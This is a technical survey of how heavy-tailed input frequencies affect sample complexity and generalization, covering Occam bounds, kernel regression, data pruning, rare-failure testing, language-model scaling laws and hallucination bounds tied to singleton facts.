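A rule with expected loss above ε fits n random examples with probability at most e^(−εn). Now give each rule its own threshold,

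ε = (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n.

The chance that a given rule fits the sample even though its error exceeds its threshold is then at most δ × 2^(−K). These chances add up to at most δ over all rules, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule that fits the whole sample has an error of at most (0.69K + ln(1/δ))/n. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) give this proof in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*. The result is usually called the Occam bound.

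For K = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 696/n, so 1% error takes about 70,000 examples. The proof doesn't use the probabilities p_j, so this number is the same for the geometric distribution as for a power law with γ = 1.1. A memorizer needs 144 examples for the geometric distribution and 3 × 10^22 for the power law. Knowing that a 1,000-bit rule exists therefore helps a lot under a heavy tail but little under a light one. The memorizer and the rule learner need about the same number of examples near γ = 1.7.

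The bound works because there are few short programs. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains that if rules may take too many bits to specify, some wrong rule will fit the sample by chance. Arbitrary labels have this problem. A sample of 10,000 examples at γ = 1.1 contains about 5,300 distinct inputs, so a table of their yes/no labels takes at least 5,300 bits, not counting the bits that identify the inputs. The bound is then at least 0.37, which is higher than the 0.24 error of a memorizer that guesses on new inputs.

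If the rule makes some training mistakes, Seldin's version of the bound limits the gap to √((0.69K + ln(1/δ))/(2n)). For K = 1,000, this bound falls to 0.01 at 3.5 million examples, again for every distribution. A decision tree that asks ten yes/no questions in a fixed order has 1,024 possible endpoints, and Seldin's way of counting gives it a K of 1,035 bits, nearly all for the endpoints' labels.

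### What a short rule does not guarantee

The guarantee bounds the average error over inputs. If that error is at most 1%, the rule must be correct on every input with probability above 1%, but there are only six such inputs under the geometric distribution and seven under a power law with γ = 2 or γ = 1.1. The rule could be wrong on any one of the others.

It also applies only to inputs from the training distribution. Elsewhere, a preference for short rules can lead to wrong answers. In an example by Yang and colleagues, the correct rule accepts only strings of some 0s followed by equally many 1s. The learner sees every string of up to four bits, and only 01 and 0011 qualify. "Accept 01 and 0011" may be a shorter program than the correct rule, but it rejects every longer string that it should accept.

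They tested this with small networks that evaluate nested arithmetic expressions. One network read the entire record of its earlier steps, and the other saw only the subproblem it was working on. Given enough data, both reached nearly perfect accuracy on new expressions from the training distribution. The researchers then trained on records of up to 595 tokens and tested on records 1.25 to 1.5 times that long. The network that read the entire record got 24.5% of the answers right, and the one that saw only its current subproblem got 99.3%.

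In another test, an intermediate value visible in the full record always equaled the answer during training but not afterwards. The network with the full record copied that value 92.7% of the time and got 7.0% of answers right, while the restricted network got 87.3% right. A rule learned from common inputs can therefore fail systematically on rare inputs that look different, even if its average error is very low.

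The learner must also find short rules, and whether large neural networks do so is debated. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's description length from its training run. They train on growing portions of the data, add up the log loss on each next portion, and subtract the final network's loss on the whole training set. This difference, which is related to the redundancy in data compression, had a correlation above 0.9 with the generalization error on two sets of small images, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They also use it to prove a generalization bound for networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly.

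One version of the Occam argument does not need random inputs. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) considers a learner that averages the predictions of all programs up to a certain length, giving more weight to those that have predicted well so far. If a K-bit program generates the labels, the learner's total excess log loss over any sequence of inputs is at most K bits. With noise-free yes/no labels, each mistake adds at least one bit of loss, so the learner makes at most 1,000 mistakes on a 1,000-bit rule, even if an opponent picks the inputs. With arbitrary labels, it loses about one bit on each new input, or about 350,000 bits in a million examples at γ = 1.1.

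This learner receives the right answer after every prediction, so the bound does not cover a system that stops learning before the inputs change. The learner also has to run an astronomical number of programs. Bushnaq proves a similar bound for neural networks, where K is the number of bits needed to specify the parameters precisely enough to match a good predictor on every possible input. We don't yet know how large that number is for real networks.

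### Inputs built from shared rules

*Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* analyzes a case in which the learner has to discover many rules, some of them rare. The model generates each input from its label. A rule replaces the label with two symbols, further rules replace each of these with two more, and so on. The learner receives only the final sequence of symbols. With three rounds of replacement, 25 symbols at each level and 25 rules per symbol, there are 25^8 possible inputs, or 1.5 × 10^11, but only 1,875 rules.

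A network can discover the rules because all pairs of symbols that come from the same hidden symbol have the same correlation with the label. With enough data to distinguish these correlations from sampling noise, the network can treat such pairs as interchangeable. If all rules are equally common, this happens for all of them at nearly the same time, at around 25^4 ≈ 390,000 examples, and the error drops suddenly.

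Now let the rules at one level follow a power law, so that the k-th most common rule for a symbol has share f_k. Learning that rule takes about 15,625/f_k examples. With γ = 2, the most common rule takes about 25,000 examples and the rarest about 16 million. The network classifies an input correctly if it knows the rules behind all four pairs in the last row, and for long lists of rules its error is roughly

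4 × (n/15,625)^(−(γ−1)/γ).

The exponent is the same as for a learner that memorizes each input. Because the inputs share structure, the network can learn rules instead of individual inputs, and there are far fewer rules. But the rules have a long tail too, and the rare ones still take many examples because the network cannot deduce them from the common ones. Because of the factor of 15,625, there is a long stretch with little improvement before the power law begins.

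The researchers trained convolutional networks on two-level data, varying γ and the number of rules, and the error curves agreed closely with the predictions. When they divided n by the predicted scale, the curves for different numbers of rules coincided. Making the rules unequal at a different level of the hierarchy gave a similar curve.

Predicting the last symbol of a sequence from the earlier ones gives a different result. The network first learns to use the nearest symbols, then progressively longer stretches of context. In the experiments, which had 32 symbols and 8 rules per symbol, each additional level of context takes about 64 times as much data and cuts the remaining avoidable loss to a quarter. The loss therefore falls like n^(−1/3), whatever the value of γ. Transformers trained on such data followed this rate for rule distributions ranging from uniform to all the probability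 on a single rule. The power law changed only the details of the curve and the loss at which it levels off. The memorizer's exponent did appear in data with a single level, where the network only has to learn the list of short sequences.

Real language is less regular than this model. Sentences have trees of varying shape, and a phrase's meaning can depend on context in ways that such rules cannot express.

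### Features from common examples

Shared structure can also let a learner classify a rare kind of input after one example. *Long-Tailed Learning Requires Feature Learning* (Laurent, von Brecht and Bresson, 2023) uses sentences whose words belong to hidden concepts. "Cheese, butter, lettuce, chicken, leek" and "butter, yogurt, carrot, beef, lettuce" have different words at every position, but both follow the pattern dairy, dairy, vegetable, meat, vegetable. A learner that has learned the concepts from common patterns can label the second sentence after seeing the first.

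In one of their settings, sentences have nine words from a vocabulary of 150, divided equally into five concepts. A pattern specifies the concept of each word, so it can produce 30^9 ≈ 2 × 10^13 sentences. Each of the 1,000 categories has one rare pattern that occurs once in training. A learner that knows the concepts can label every sentence correctly by copying the label of the most similar training sentence. A learner that uses any fixed measure of similarity, chosen without knowing the task, fails on more than 98.4% of the rare sentences on average over all possible tasks, compared with 99.9% for guessing.

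The average includes every way of dividing the words into concepts, which is more uncertainty than anyone faces with real language. The result still explains why one example of a rare input can be enough for one learner and useless for another, depending on what each has learned from the common examples.

### Continuous inputs: eigenvalues in place of frequencies

With continuous inputs, a learner has to rely on similarity between inputs. Kernel regression does this with a fixed similarity function, the kernel. Any kernel determines a ranked list of basic functions, much as a Fourier series runs from slow waves to faster ones. The weight of the j-th function is its eigenvalue λ_j. Kernel regression learns functions with large eigenvalues first. In linear regression, the eigenvalues are the variances of the data along different directions.

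For noise-free labels, *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) approximates the error of kernel regression on n examples as the part of the target function beyond the first n basic functions. Similarly, a learner that knew the labels of the n most common inputs would have an error equal to the total probability of the rest. A memorizer does much worse, because n random examples cover only about n^(1/γ) inputs under a power law. In kernel regression, every example carries information about all the basic functions at once.

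With noisy labels, the cost depends on how many functions the method tries to fit. Let the eigenvalues fall like j^(−γ), and let α control how freely the method may fit the data. The number of functions it effectively fits is then about (αn)^(1/γ), which for fixed α grows like the number of inputs with p_j ≥ 1/n. Each function adds noise to the estimate, while a small α pulls the estimate too strongly toward zero. Flynn (2025), in *Relative Information Gain and Gaussian Process Regression*, proves a bound of order

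((αn)^(1/γ) + 1/α)/n.

The two terms are equal when α = n^(−1/(γ+1)), and the error is then of order n^(−γ/(γ+1)). For exponentially decaying eigenvalues, the error is of order (ln n)/n. No method has a better worst-case rate in either case.

| Decay | Extra data to halve a memorizer's error | Extra data to halve the kernel-regression bound |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2 times | slightly more than 2 times |
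| Power law, γ = 2 | 4 times | 2.8 times |
| Power law, γ = 1.5 | 8 times | 3.2 times |
| Power law, γ = 1.1 | about 2,000 times | 3.8 times |

A slowly decaying list does far less harm here because Flynn assumes that the target function has a finite norm in the kernel's function space, which prevents it from relying heavily on functions with small eigenvalues. He measures the error at the training inputs, so the result concerns how well the method removes noise, not how well it predicts in regions without data.

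*Generalisation and benign over-fitting for linear regression onto random functional covariates* (2025) finds that the part of the error due to noise falls like n^(−(γ−1)/γ) for γ above 2, and like (ln n)/n under exponential decay. The number of distinct inputs divided by n, which also determined how much noisy labels add to a memorizer's error, falls at the same rates.

#### When slow decay helps

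Slow decay becomes an advantage if the method fits noisy labels exactly. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, study this case for a growing number of examples. The error then tends to the noise variance multiplied by

n / (n − (L_1² + L_2² + L_3² + …)),

where L_j, between 0 and 1, is the extent to which the method has learned the j-th function, and the L_j add up to n. If the eigenvalues fall quickly, about n functions have L_j near 1. Their squares then also add up to nearly n, and the error explodes. If the eigenvalues fall slowly, the method spreads the noise over very many functions with small L_j, and the sum of squares is much smaller.

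For a power law, the squares add up to (1 − 1/γ)n, so the factor is exactly γ. A model that fits every noisy label therefore has an error only 10% above the unavoidable noise when γ = 1.1, but twice the noise when γ = 2. Under exponential decay, the factor grows without limit. For eigenvalues proportional to 1/(j (ln j)²), the error tends to the noise alone. If input frequencies follow that same formula, a memorizer must square its sample size to halve its error.

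The formula comes from approximations in statistical physics, but simulations with 1,024 examples matched the predicted factor. *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (2023) later gave a general criterion based on the effective rank r_k, the sum of all eigenvalues after the k-th, divided by the largest of them. Overfitting is harmless if k/r_k tends to 0, multiplies the error by a constant factor if k/r_k tends to a positive number, and is catastrophic if k/r_k grows without limit. For a power law, k/r_k tends to γ − 1, which equals the excess error in units of the noise.

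Mallinar and colleagues also trained image classifiers on data with wrong labels. Networks trained until they fit every label kept an error above the optimum however much data they had, as happens under a power law, while those stopped early came close to the optimum. Any fixed penalty against overfitting has the same effect in kernel regression, so slow decay is an advantage only for learners that fit the noise.

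### Choosing the training inputs

A learner that can choose which inputs to have labeled should start with the most common ones. If the inputs beyond rank J have total probability ε, it needs J labels to cover the rest. Under a power law, J is of order ε^(−1/(γ−1)), while random sampling needs of order ε^(−γ/(γ−1)) examples, which is more by a factor of order 1/ε for every γ. Random sampling needs more because the J-th input has a probability of about (γ − 1)ε/J and so takes about J/((γ − 1)ε) draws to find, while a learner that chooses needs only one label for each of the J inputs.

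Choosing exactly which inputs to label is often impossible, but one can still change how often each kind occurs. If training inputs have probabilities q_j and test inputs p_j, a memorizer's expected error after n training examples is the sum of p_j(1 − q_j)^n. Minimizing this sum makes q_j roughly proportional to ln(p_j/p_J) up to a cutoff rank J, and zero beyond it. At γ = 2 and 1% error, the most common input then makes up 4% of the training examples instead of 61%. The table gives the number of training examples needed for 1% error.

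| Distribution | Chosen inputs | Random, best training distribution | Random, test distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, p_j = 2^(−j) | 7 | 30 | 144 |
| Power law, γ = 2 | 61 | 230 | 4,800 |
| Power law, γ = 1.5 | 5,900 | 20,000 | 830,000 |
| Power law, γ = 1.1 | 6 × 10^19 | 1.6 × 10^20 | 3 × 10^22 |

Flattening the training distribution gives most of the possible reduction in training data. Near γ = 1, however, even a several-hundredfold reduction leaves an impossibly large number of examples.

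Both methods require knowing which inputs are common, which a learner can easily estimate from unlabeled data. At γ = 2, it can collect 4,800 random inputs and label each distinct one once, which takes about 96 labels instead of 61. If labels are noisy, each input would need several.

#### When the rare inputs are the informative ones

In the examples above, all labels are equally informative, so the best strategy is to label common inputs. However, *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (Pérez-Guijarro, 2025) proves that some classes of rules can be learned efficiently only if the training distribution differs from the test distribution. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert, and much of cryptography depends on them.

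Each rule in the construction has a secret key, say of 100 bits, and its labels are hard to predict without the key. The test inputs are random 100-bit strings. On 100 particular strings, the labels are the bits of the key. These strings have a total probability of about 8 × 10^(−29), so a random training sample almost certainly contains none of them, and an efficient learner gets at most about three quarters of the labels right when the keys are long. If the training inputs are instead drawn at random from those 100 strings, a learner has the whole key after about 520 draws and can then compute every other label.

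The example also shows a limit of the Occam bound. A 100-bit key gives a bound of 1% after about 7,200 ordinary examples, so the sample contains enough information to find the rule, but we lack a fast way to find it.

Pérez-Guijarro also shows that when all test inputs are equally likely, drawing training inputs from the same distribution is best if only the number of distinct training inputs matters. This agrees with the memorizer's formula, which gives equal q_j when the p_j are equal.

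#### Pruning a data set

Pruning discards the least useful examples from an existing dataset. As in the compression bounds, a memorizer with noise-free labels needs only one copy of each input. Under a power law, its error falls like k^(−(γ−1)) in the number k of examples kept, compared with n^(−(γ−1)/γ) in the number n of random examples. At γ = 2, halving the error takes twice as many examples with pruning and four times as many with random sampling. Under the geometric distribution, the error falls exponentially, roughly halving with each additional example kept.

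In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) showed that learners that generalize can have a similar gain. In a solvable model, error fell exponentially with the number of examples kept after pruning, provided that a good score ranked the examples and a larger share was discarded as the original dataset grew. The error of image classifiers trained on pruned data also fell faster than a power law. It was best to keep hard examples when data were plentiful and easy ones when data were scarce.

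Ayed and Hayou (2023), in *Data Pruning and Neural Scaling Laws*, examined why methods that score individual examples perform poorly under heavy pruning. When 30% or less of the data remains, random selection does better than most of these methods. Accuracy fell when Feldman and Zhang removed memorized images from CIFAR-100, which illustrates the risk of pruning for rare inputs.

Pruning saves computation during training but does not reduce the data one has to collect. For the memorizer at γ = 2, one still has to collect 4,800 examples to end up with the 96 worth keeping.

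### Testing for rare failures

Testing a finished system on n fresh random inputs is the simplest case of the Occam argument, since there is only one rule and K is zero. If the system makes no errors on these inputs, its true error rate is at most ln(1/δ)/n with confidence 1 − δ, or about 3/n at 95% confidence. Showing that the error rate is at most 1% therefore takes about 300 tests without an error, and showing that it is at most one in a million takes about 3 million, whatever the input distribution.

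Three hundred random tests contain about 9 different inputs under the geometric distribution, 24 under a power law with γ = 2, and 220 under one with γ = 1.1. The certificate is the same in all three cases because it limits the total probability of failure. It does not show that the system works on any particular untested input. A system that fails on a whole class of inputs with total probability 1 in 1,000 passes all 300 tests about three times in four.

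A tester who knows which kinds of input are rare can sample them directly. Suppose rare names make up 1% of all inputs. Three hundred error-free tests on random rare names limit the error rate on rare names to 1%, and their contribution to the overall error rate to 0.01%. Random testing would need about 30,000 inputs to include 300 rare names. The tests have to be a random sample of the rare group, weighted by how often each name occurs, because tests on a hand-picked list measure only the error on that list.

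The tests also have to be fresh. If developers fix the failures and rerun the same tests, a perfect score no longer supports the 3/n bound, because a model could pass by memorizing the answers.

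## Language models: measured exponents, learning curves and bounds

A memorizer needs about 360,000 examples to reach 10% error at γ = 1.23 but only 840 at γ = 1.5, so the theory is of little use for language models without measurements of γ. These models learn to predict the next token, a word or word fragment, from the tokens before it. Unlike a memorizer, they can use patterns learned from some inputs on others, but no rule lets them infer one person's birthday from another's.

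### Measured exponents

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* plots the frequency of the 5,000 most common tokens against their rank on logarithmic scales and takes the slope as γ. This gives 0.918 for WikiText (Wikipedia articles), 1.114 for WritingPrompts (stories from Reddit) and 1.5 for CodeContests (solutions to programming problems). In *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) fitted the same kind of line to two other collections and found 0.935 for 2 million tokens of Wikipedia and 0.944 for 2.1 billion tokens of web text.

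The exponent of 1.23 in *Predictable Confabulations* describes concepts instead of words, and comes from the number of scholarly works on each of 65,026 concepts in OpenAlex, a public catalog of research. A least-squares line gives 1.23, with a 95% interval from 1.18 to 1.30, and a maximum-likelihood fit gives 1.24. The slope steepens from about 1 among broad fields to between 3 and 4 among niche topics, so the counts for rare concepts fall off much faster than they would with a constant exponent of 1.23. Part of that steepening may come from the catalog, which probably covers small topics less completely.

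Under a power law, the singletons' share of the sample falls as n^(1/γ − 1), the same rate as the missing mass.

| Material | γ | Exponent of the singleton share | Extra data to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText | 0.918 | +0.09 | formula fails |
| Web text | 0.944 | +0.06 | formula fails |
| WritingPrompts | 1.114 | −0.10 | about 870 times |
| Research concepts | 1.23 | −0.19 | about 41 times |
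| CodeContests | 1.5 | −0.33 | 8 times |

The interval around the exponent 1.23 alone means that the figure of 41 could be anywhere between 20 and 94. For γ below 1, the formula gives a singleton share that keeps growing with n, which is impossible, so the finite-vocabulary version of Zipf's law is a better guide. The slopes for WikiText, WritingPrompts and CodeContests also come from the 5,000 most common tokens, while singletons are among the rarest. A model's vocabulary is finite too, typically around 50,000 tokens, and nearly all of them will appear many times in billions of tokens of text. New facts and word combinations keep appearing as the text grows, but their exponent is harder to measure.

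*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* uses token exponents to predict how entropy calibration changes with scale. When a model writes a long text, its uncertainty about the next token tends to rise until it exceeds the model's log loss on human writing. The proposed cause is that the model occasionally produces a token it saw only once in training, which disrupts everything after it. If so, the excess uncertainty should shrink with scale at the singleton rate, hardly at all for prose and with exponent −0.33 for code.

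The researchers measured this excess in four families of models with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters. The exponent was about 0 for prose and −0.2 for code in the two older families, and about −0.13 for prose and −0.35 for code in the two newer ones. With an exponent of −0.10, making the excess ten times smaller takes 10^10 times as much data. The ordering is as predicted, but it is based on three collections of text, and the comparison assumes that the amount of training data grows in proportion to model size.

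### Rare facts and model size

If rarity determines what a model lacks, models should learn common facts first and rare ones last. *Predictable Confabulations* reviews earlier studies that found signs of this. Kandpal and colleagues showed that a model's accuracy on questions about an entity correlates strongly with the number of training documents that mention the entity. Mallen and colleagues found that models can rely on memory only for popular entities and need to look up documents for the rest.

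The experiment in *Predictable Confabulations* covers more models and puts both variables into one formula. Researchers prompted 38 language models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics range from climate change, with about 1.2 million works in OpenAlex, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. An automated checker compared each reference's title, authors, year, venue and identifier with public catalogs, and another model judged whether the reference was relevant. The product of the two scores is a quality between 0 and 1. Human reviewers agreed with the checker in 94.4% of 301 ratings, and it never accepted a reference that they considered fabricated. (One of the researchers co-founded the company behind the checker, and the other four ran this validation.)

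For 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the best fit is

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19),

where P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the formula gives 0.58 on climate change and 0.15 on rural school dropout. Dividing the two slopes shows how size and frequency trade off. A topic with a tenth as many works needs a model with about twice as many parameters to reach the same quality.

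The formula accounts for 60% of the variance, of which model size alone explains 42 points. Quality rose with topic frequency in 37 of the 38 models. Even DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model tested with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. The researchers estimate that raising the second score to 0.90 would take roughly 50 trillion parameters. (The published coefficients, which are rounded, give about 33 trillion, and either figure extrapolates far beyond the fitted range.)

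The references that models get right show the same pattern within topics. Larger models recall less-cited papers. Among the real papers that Llama 3.1 recalled, the median paper had 2,419 citations for the version with 8 billion parameters and 806 for the version with 405 billion. Very small models reuse templates. Eight of the nine political science references from a model with 1 billion parameters were the same 1971 book with different years.

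This supports the prediction that models learn rare facts last, but it doesn't show why. Larger models usually train on more text too, and the researchers had no access to any model's training data. A model may fail on an obscure paper because the paper was not in its data, which is the only way a memorizer can fail, or because it saw the paper but did not retain it. The researchers favor the second explanation. In their account, a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so recalling one brings interference from the others. A concept is recoverable only if its signal, which grows with its frequency, exceeds that noise. If they are right, one occurrence in training is often not enough, and the sample sizes calculated for a memorizer are too low for rare facts.

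### Singletons and false statements

A model that lacks a fact may still produce an answer. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, argue that a good statistical model of text has to do so at a rate set by the singletons, the facts that appear exactly once in the training data. They assume that the training documents are independent draws, each with at most one fact, and all true. They also assume that the facts are arbitrary, so nothing in the data distinguishes an unseen truth from an unseen falsehood. Finally, they assume that the model is calibrated, which means that if we group statements by the probability the model gives them, each group is as likely in the model's output as in the language it learned from.

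The unseen true facts have a total probability equal to the missing mass, and a calibrated model must assign at least that much to the groups that contain them. But it can't distinguish the unseen truths from the falsehoods in the same groups, which are far more numerous. For example, a person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones. Nearly all of the assigned probability therefore goes to false statements, and the Good-Turing estimator gives its approximate size.

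Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the result to models that answer questions and may say "I don't know". Each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from a list with at least W wrong ones. The singleton rate is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by n. With 99% probability, the model's rate of false answers is at least

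singleton rate − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln n)/√n − miscalibration.

They also give a calibrated learner whose false-answer rate is at most the singleton rate plus 13/√n, so for large n calibration does not force a false-answer rate much above the singleton rate.

Suppose that 20% of the training examples are birthdays that occur only once, and that the model is perfectly calibrated. With 10,000 examples, the third term is 0.90, so the bound is vacuous. The bound is 7.7% with a million examples and 18% with 100 million.

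The singleton rate depends on the tail. With a billion examples from a power law with γ = 1.23, it is about 2.3%, and the theorem implies a false-birthday rate of at least 1.2%. With γ = 2 it is 0.002%, which is smaller than the correction terms, so the theorem no longer implies any errors. Under exponential decay the singleton rate is smaller still. The theorem therefore predicts a noticeable rate of false statements only for facts whose frequencies have a heavy tail.

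#### What the argument leaves out

The theorem does not cover facts that follow from rules, because a model can learn the rule. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), which applies the framework to scientific claims, gives a novel's publication year as a typical arbitrary fact, since a model can learn it only through repetition. A scientific claim may follow partly from known principles, in which case the bound would be too pessimistic.

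Paper titles are arbitrary, but Kalai and Vempala point out that most papers appear in several places, such as reference lists and their authors' web pages. They conclude that singletons don't make invented references unavoidable, and suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause. The recall experiments are consistent with this, since larger models invented references less often.

The theorem also covers only base models, which have been trained to predict text and have had no further training. Kalai and colleagues note that a program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise says "I don't know" makes no false statements but isn't calibrated. Base models are nearly calibrated because their training minimizes log loss. If a model gave its more probable statements too much or too little total probability, rescaling those probabilities would lower the loss, so training tends to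 remove the discrepancy. Later training for helpfulness and accuracy can reduce false statements while making the model less calibrated. Kalai and colleagues attribute the remaining false statements partly to benchmarks. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers only as right or wrong, so a guess always has a better expected score than "I don't know".

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that calibration is not needed. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it produces a statement that was not in its training data. If every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, and true ones are rare, then most innovations are false, however the model arrived at them. Without an extra assumption about the probabilities of unseen facts, Kalai and Vempala's 2023 bound becomes vacuous once n exceeds roughly the number of possible statements per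 fact, which for birthdays is a few hundred documents. Das and Srivastava's bounds avoid this problem because they depend on the innovation rate and not on n. They conclude that more data alone cannot eliminate false statements in a model that keeps innovating.

A "fact" here is any statement that the source could produce, so a true sentence that would never appear in the source counts as false. The theorem also assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which rules out deduction. It therefore doesn't cover a model that innovates by working out a new consequence of known facts.

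#### Experiments with controlled singleton rates

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, varied the singleton rate. They first used models that choose each word from the previous word alone, trained on 10,000 film records listing an actor, a co-star, the title, the director, the genre and the year. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the rate of false records rose from about 0 to about 50%. It rose half as much as the singleton rate because these models also became less calibrated, and the bound subtracts miscalibration.

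They then trained four small transformers on synthetic biographies with singleton rates between 15.5% and 99.8%. Models trained at lower singleton rates again made fewer false statements. In one model, at a singleton rate of about 28%, repeating 5% of the training examples ten times during the last third of training reduced false statements by about 40%. It did so by making the model overconfident about the repeated examples, and so less well calibrated. In both GPT-2 models, however, late repetition increased false statements, while repetition at the start reduced them by 8–10%. Repeating examples at both stages didn't help any of the four models.

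Miao and Kearns report that heavy-tailed data lower the singleton rate. This seems to contradict the results above because "heavy-tailed" here describes the number of copies per fact. They fixed a list of facts and drew the number of copies of each from a Pareto distribution, so a heavy tail means that a few facts have a very large number of copies. In terms of rank, a Pareto shape of 1.5 corresponds to γ = 1/1.5 ≈ 0.67 and a shape of 0.5 to γ = 2, so a heavier tail in the number of copies means a lighter tail of rare facts.

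### Deriving learning curves from the statistics of text

The test loss of language models falls with the number of training tokens n approximately as

floor + B n^(−s),

where the floor is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. A popular explanation traces this power law to Zipf-like frequencies. If a model acquires separate pieces of knowledge whose frequencies follow a power law, the loss falls at the memorizer's rate, s = (γ − 1)/γ. Michaud and colleagues, whose result *Predictable Confabulations* quotes, estimated γ ≈ 1.24 for such pieces inside a language model. That gives s ≈ 0.19.

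Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict s without using word frequencies at all. Their theory concerns how far back a model can usefully look. The correlation between two tokens falls with the distance k between them, roughly like k^(−b). Estimates from n tokens have random errors of order n^(−1/2), so a model can detect the correlation only while k^(−b) exceeds n^(−1/2). That limits it to the last n^(1/(2b)) tokens or so. The uncertainty about the next token, given the previous k, exceeds its floor by about k^(−a). Substituting the longest usable distance for k gives an excess loss of

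n^(−a/(2b)).

For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by AI, the measured exponents are a = 0.325 and b = 0.88, which predict s = 0.185. For WikiText they are 0.265 and 0.94, which predict s = 0.141. At these rates, halving the excess loss takes about 42 times as much data for TinyStories and about 140 times as much for WikiText. The loss curves of transformers trained from scratch on each collection agreed with the predictions over most of the tested range. The curves for different context lengths k also coincided when the data was rescaled by k^(2b) and the loss by k^a.

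The theory assumes that a model quickly learns to use whatever context is available, but the experiments support this only up to a few tens of tokens. Current models process contexts of more than 100,000 tokens.

The TinyStories exponent of 0.185 is almost identical to the memorizer's exponent of 0.187 at γ = 1.23, but the mechanisms are different. One involves distance within a text and the other how often a fact occurs, so a measured exponent near 0.19 isn't enough to identify the mechanism.

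Enoch and Dohmatob do start from Zipf-like frequencies, but they limit the model's size instead of its data. Their model predicts the next word from the current one, and represents each word by a list of m fixed random numbers, where m is much smaller than the vocabulary V. With plenty of data, the part of the avoidable loss that remains depends on γ:

- If γ is above 1, it falls like m^(−(γ−1)).
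- If γ = 1, it is about ln(V/m)/ln V. With 50,000 words, that is 43% for m = 500 and 21% for m = 5,000.
- If γ is below 1, it stays near 100% for a very large vocabulary unless m grows in proportion to V.

These are essentially the rates at which the total probability of the words beyond rank m falls as m grows. A model of width m does about as well as one that has learned only the m most common words, and further data cannot remove the remaining loss. For the WikiText-2 and web-text collections, with γ near 0.94, the measured losses matched the theory closely. The model is linear and uses one word of context, so it shows how a heavy tail can make model size the limiting factor but doesn't predict a real model's exponent.

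### Power-law curves without power-law data

Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, tested whether a power law in the loss requires one in the data. They trained two-layer transformers on random walks over a network of 8,192 points joined by about 50,000 random links. Each step moves to a neighboring point chosen uniformly at random, and the model predicts the next point. The points have similar numbers of neighbors, so neither their frequencies nor the transitions between them follow a power law.

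The loss still fell as a power law in the amount of data, with an average exponent of 0.75. The best power-law fit had a mean squared error 24 times smaller than the best exponential fit. Barkeshli and colleagues then made the data gradually more like language by training on word pairs sampled from real text and on text written by very small transformers.

| Training data | Exponent in data | Exponent in parameters |
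|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 0.75 | 1.03 |
| Word pairs from real text | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Real text | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

Some of this follows from using log loss, under which the excess loss from estimating the probabilities falls only as 1/n even when nothing is rare. Counting transitions in the random walks would give an exponent of 1, so the transformers did worse than counting. A network with power-law connections gave similar curves to the random network.

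This result makes a power-law learning curve weaker evidence that the data are heavy-tailed. The tail may still matter for language, since the exponent in data dropped from 0.75 to about 0.5 as the training data became more like text.

Barkeshli and colleagues also found that, for six models trained on the same text, leaving the floor out of the fit nearly halved the exponent in the number of parameters. When they refitted the published losses behind a standard scaling law, the exponents in data ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6 and averaged 0.41. If these were memorizer's exponents, the average would imply γ ≈ 1.7, a much lighter tail than anyone has measured for words or research concepts. Cagnetta and colleagues fitted *a* to the loss without subtracting a floor, which may explain why their predictions of 0.14 and 0.185 are much lower.

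### Bounds for real language models

For a language model, the input is the entire preceding context, and nearly every context longer than a few words occurs only once in the training data. The number of distinct inputs is therefore close to n, so any bound based on it, including the total variation and compression bounds for a memorizer, is vacuous. An Occam bound can avoid this because it depends on the length of the model's description, not on the number of distinct inputs.

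Useful bounds were hard to get at first because the argument requires independent examples. Whole documents may be roughly independent, but language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. To get a bound below the trivial value, researchers had to compress models more than a hundredfold, which ruined their performance. Lotfi and colleagues later bounded the loss per token instead. They keep the training contexts fixed and ask how the loss would change if each next token were drawn again, so every token counts as an example.

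Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, tighten this bound for models whose size and data make the best use of a given computing budget. Such models have about one parameter for every 20 training tokens. Storing each parameter in b bits gives a complexity per token of

C = (parameters/tokens) × b × ln 2,

plus a negligible term for the confidence level. With high probability, the expected loss on redrawn tokens is at most the training loss plus

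C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + quantization gap.

Three quantities determine the result: the number of parameters per token, which sets C; the variation Σ of the loss from token to token; and the quantization gap, which is the loss added by rounding the parameters to b bits. The smoothing that bounds the log loss adds the term √(2C).

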